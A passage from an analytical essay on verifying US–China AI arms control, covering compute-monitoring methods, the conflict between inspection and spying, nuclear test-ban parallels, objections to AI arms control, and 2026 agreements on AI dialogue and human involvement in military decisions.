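3. A jointly run technical body receives narrow reports on how the chips are used, and compares them with lists of chips and other evidence.
4. If something does not match, the body asks for limited access to the site.
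5. The states decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what will happen after one.

This agreement would only give each side warning of what the other was training, without limiting AI development. Daley considers this easier to negotiate than a cap. The warning would have to come during training, because the most important step is over once a developer has finished a model and copied its weights.

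Nobody would have to decide whether a run was civilian or military, since every run above the threshold would count. That makes detection easier, but inspections could still reveal sensitive information. To confirm the size of a run, inspectors might ask how many chips it uses, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

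### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley argues that better monitoring can also enable better spying, even when the instruments stay outside the building. Reports that contain only totals may, over time, show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computers are. An intelligence agency could combine such reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, and store them until better AI systems can extract more.

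Daley expects fear of spying to lead a state to restrict access, which would leave its rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government would then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which would make the fear of spying worse.

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much uncertainty and spying it could accept, not on a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

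Opponents of a full test ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a compute agreement could similarly object that a rival might split a training run between many small sites.

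The test-ban talks are good evidence that inspections create a conflict between assurance and secrecy, but weaker evidence that better instruments make agreement harder. Some scholars think improved satellites had the opposite effect in the 1970s, helping to make that decade's missile agreements possible.

### Ways to check compute without revealing everything

Researchers have proposed several ways to check what a data centre does without revealing most of its secrets. These methods are at very different stages of development, and most measure quantity or check a declaration.

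The simplest form of monitoring is a declared inventory. The owner lists its chips by serial number, and inspectors visit to check a sample. This needs no new technology, though inspectors would have to guard against replicas like those alleged in the Shao smuggling case. Checking the inventory also would not help inspectors find chips that the owner left off the list.

Tamper-evident logs record what the listed chips do. The software adds a short digital fingerprint to each entry, calculated from the entry and from the fingerprint before it:

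fingerprint(n) = H(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

H is a standard function whose output, called a fingerprint, changes completely if even one character of the input changes. If an inspector keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, the owner cannot alter an old entry in the log without causing a mismatch. But the owner could still make a false entry, so the log needs a reliable source of information.

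Chips could themselves provide evidence of how they are used, through attestation. A chip uses a secret key built into its hardware to sign a statement about the software it is running, and an inspector can check the signature without visiting the site. However, the owner has the chip for years and may be able to tamper with it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that monitoring software secure enough for this purpose does not yet exist.

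They tested an alternative that does not rely on the chip's honesty, a trusted meter on the power supply. Their earlier work used power to tell training from inference. This time they measured Nvidia A100 chips to find out how much extra computation an owner could hide behind declared work:

| What the inspector has | Computation that could stay hidden, as a share of the machine's declared capacity |
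|---|---|
| A power meter alone, in the worst case | Up to 116% |
| A power meter alone, against a schedule designed to match the expected energy use | At least 41% |
| A power meter and the strictest extra checks, including re-running declared work | Up to 5.9% |

The worst case exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. A meter alone is therefore a poor check on the amount of computing.

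Even 5.9% is a lot of computing at a very large site. Colossus 2 could perform at most about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations a month. If the same percentage applied to its newer chips, its owner could hide up to 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations a month, over four times the 10²⁶ threshold in earlier US rules. The real amount might be smaller, since 5.9% is an upper limit. A meter measures only how much computing took place, so it could not show that any of the work was civilian.

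Inspectors could instead check declared work by repeating some of it. This is difficult because AI chips round numbers and do many additions in parallel, and the order of the additions can change the answer. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two 0.4s together first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A dishonest owner could therefore blame any mismatch on rounding.

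*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to check calculations so that the owner cannot explain away a mismatch. The owner reports some extra information along with the output, which allows a checker to repeat an honestly reported calculation exactly and treat any difference as a failure. But the checker also needs the original input, which may contain military or civilian secrets. A sealed machine that did the checking and reported only "pass" or "fail" would better protect those secrets, but inspectors would not learn whether the work was civilian or military.

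Inspectors would also need to know which inputs and outputs to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic on a cluster's network connections for later verification. The design is schematic and is not meant to find computers that the owner has not declared.

Zero-knowledge proofs could require the least disclosure. They are mathematical methods for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An owner might prove that all its logged training runs stayed below an agreed threshold without showing the logs. Current versions have weaknesses. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a "hollow" model can use little computation to pass some proofs meant to show that a real model ran.

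A better proof would still need an exact statement to prove, such as "This run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations". "This run was for civilian purposes" is too vague, because no calculation on the weights or the prompts defines a civilian purpose. The states could agree on a substitute, such as a list of approved customers, but the proof's value would then depend on how well the list separated civilian from military use.

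| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in late 2026 | Could it show civilian purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips are at declared sites | Usable now | No |
| Tamper-evident log | That nobody altered the record later | Known technique, but needs a trustworthy source | Only if it records customers or content |
| Power meter | A rough limit on the amount of computing | Tested on A100 chips | No |
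| Network recorder | What went in and out of a cluster | Schematic design | Only if inspectors read the traffic |
| Re-running work | That a declared job gave the declared output | Research method | Only if inspectors read the input |
| Attestation | Which software a chip ran | Secure monitoring software does not exist | Rarely, since most software has many uses |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A precise statement about the computing | Research, with known weaknesses | Only through a substitute such as a customer list |

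Arms controllers have built instruments that reveal one fact and little else. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart without opening the missile, using a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

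That worked because the two missiles differed in something physical that both sides could measure. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, point out that AI has no comparable measurement for predicting whether a system will cause harm. There is also no such measurement for telling whether a system has a military purpose.

Daley calls the missing quality "filterability", the inspected state's ability to check exactly what a monitor collects, keeps and passes on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody knows whether these protections would work against a hostile state's intelligence services. He recommends that the two countries test possible methods together before negotiating. Scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, particularly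 because better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability.

### The objection that AI cannot be counted and capped

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the whole approach rests on a category error. Arms control limits things that inspectors can count, such as missiles. AI, in their view, is an enabling capability, more like an industrial base than a weapon. One model can write a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and a protein design in the evening, and an inspector who counted the equipment would see no change. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument.)

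They are right about purpose, as the identical chips at Livermore show, but they go too far when they add that computing time, weights, talent and electricity are all impossible to inspect or cap. They also want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips and chip-making tools, which officials cannot do without counting and tracking hardware. Counting chips inside a rival's borders is harder than counting them at the point of sale, especially when the rival makes its own, but this is a practical difficulty rather than a category error.

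Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China would cheat while American courts made the United States comply. They cite German violations of the Versailles treaty, Soviet violations of arms agreements, and China's conduct under trade agreements. This is a reason to refuse an agreement that relies on promises, but it rules out every agreement only if verification is impossible, which is less certain for the quantity of compute than for its use.

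A harder problem is whether both states want restraint. Dodge and Hochberg say that China favors AI arms control because it is behind and would gain from slowing the leader. Daley accepts part of this reasoning. If a lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leader has little reason to warn its rival about what it is training, however good the monitoring is. An agreement is more likely if both expect any lead to be short.

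### Rules on weapons and on behaviour

Instead of monitoring data centres, states could limit the weapons that carry AI. Hickey rates the hardware of a finished military system "high" for distinguishability, and governments have long experience of counting bombers and submarines. But a limit on the number of weapons would not restrict their software, which the owner could change without altering anything an inspector could see.

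Platform limits would also miss some of the most important military uses. Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006 onwards, because civilian and military models look alike and both have spread widely. Hacking and intelligence analysis need no special platform.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should concentrate on behaviour. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left states free to own them. Using such weapons is hard to hide, but with this approach nobody can detect a violation until the harm has happened.

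Some rules on behaviour are much easier to check than others. If two states agreed not to attack each other's power grids with AI, the victim of an attack would know that it had lost power, although it might struggle to prove who was responsible. A rule that a person must approve every strike would be harder to check, because a strike would look the same to the victim whether or not anyone had approved it.

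The United States and China have begun with communication and behaviour. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), though China's one-page statement gave few details.

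An incident channel is what arms controllers call a confidence-building measure. It reduces the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side can own. If an AI system caused an accident that looked like an attack, one government could call the other and explain. The other government would not have to believe the explanation, and neither would have to let inspectors into its data centres.

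Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. He referred at one point to "any military decisions", but at another only to major operations, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

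The broader version could cover a drone that picks its own target, while the narrower one might cover only the order to start a campaign. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. To prove compliance, a government would have to reveal how its commanders make decisions, which is among the things armed forces most want to keep secret.

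Bessent also said the American limits on chip sales remained in place. Those limits do not require China to let anyone into its data centres.
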